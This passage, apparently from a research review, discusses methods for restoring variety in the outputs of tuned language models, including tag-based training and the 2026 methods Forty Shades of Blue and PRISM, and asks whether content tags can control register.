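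The largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, recovered about 85% of the story variety that ordinary tuning had removed. Its average score on eight ability tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary tuned model. When the researchers added tags only during tuning, variety stayed close to the ordinary tuned level, and they conclude that tuning alone can't recover the lost variety. Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest that this is a limit of the tagging method, since different training data restored variety in models that had already been tuned.

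Two newer methods also make the choice between kinds of answer explicit. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that each select a kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains a similar control into a model, which kept the model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems varied during later reinforcement learning.

These methods address variety among answers to one prompt, and the tags in annotation-anchored training describe a text's content rather than its form, so a model could write about Baghdad, crime rates and family quarrels in the same polished style. Tags for register might help when a prompt leaves the register open. But a 500-word seed from a sermon already establishes the register, and the model would still have to learn to maintain it.
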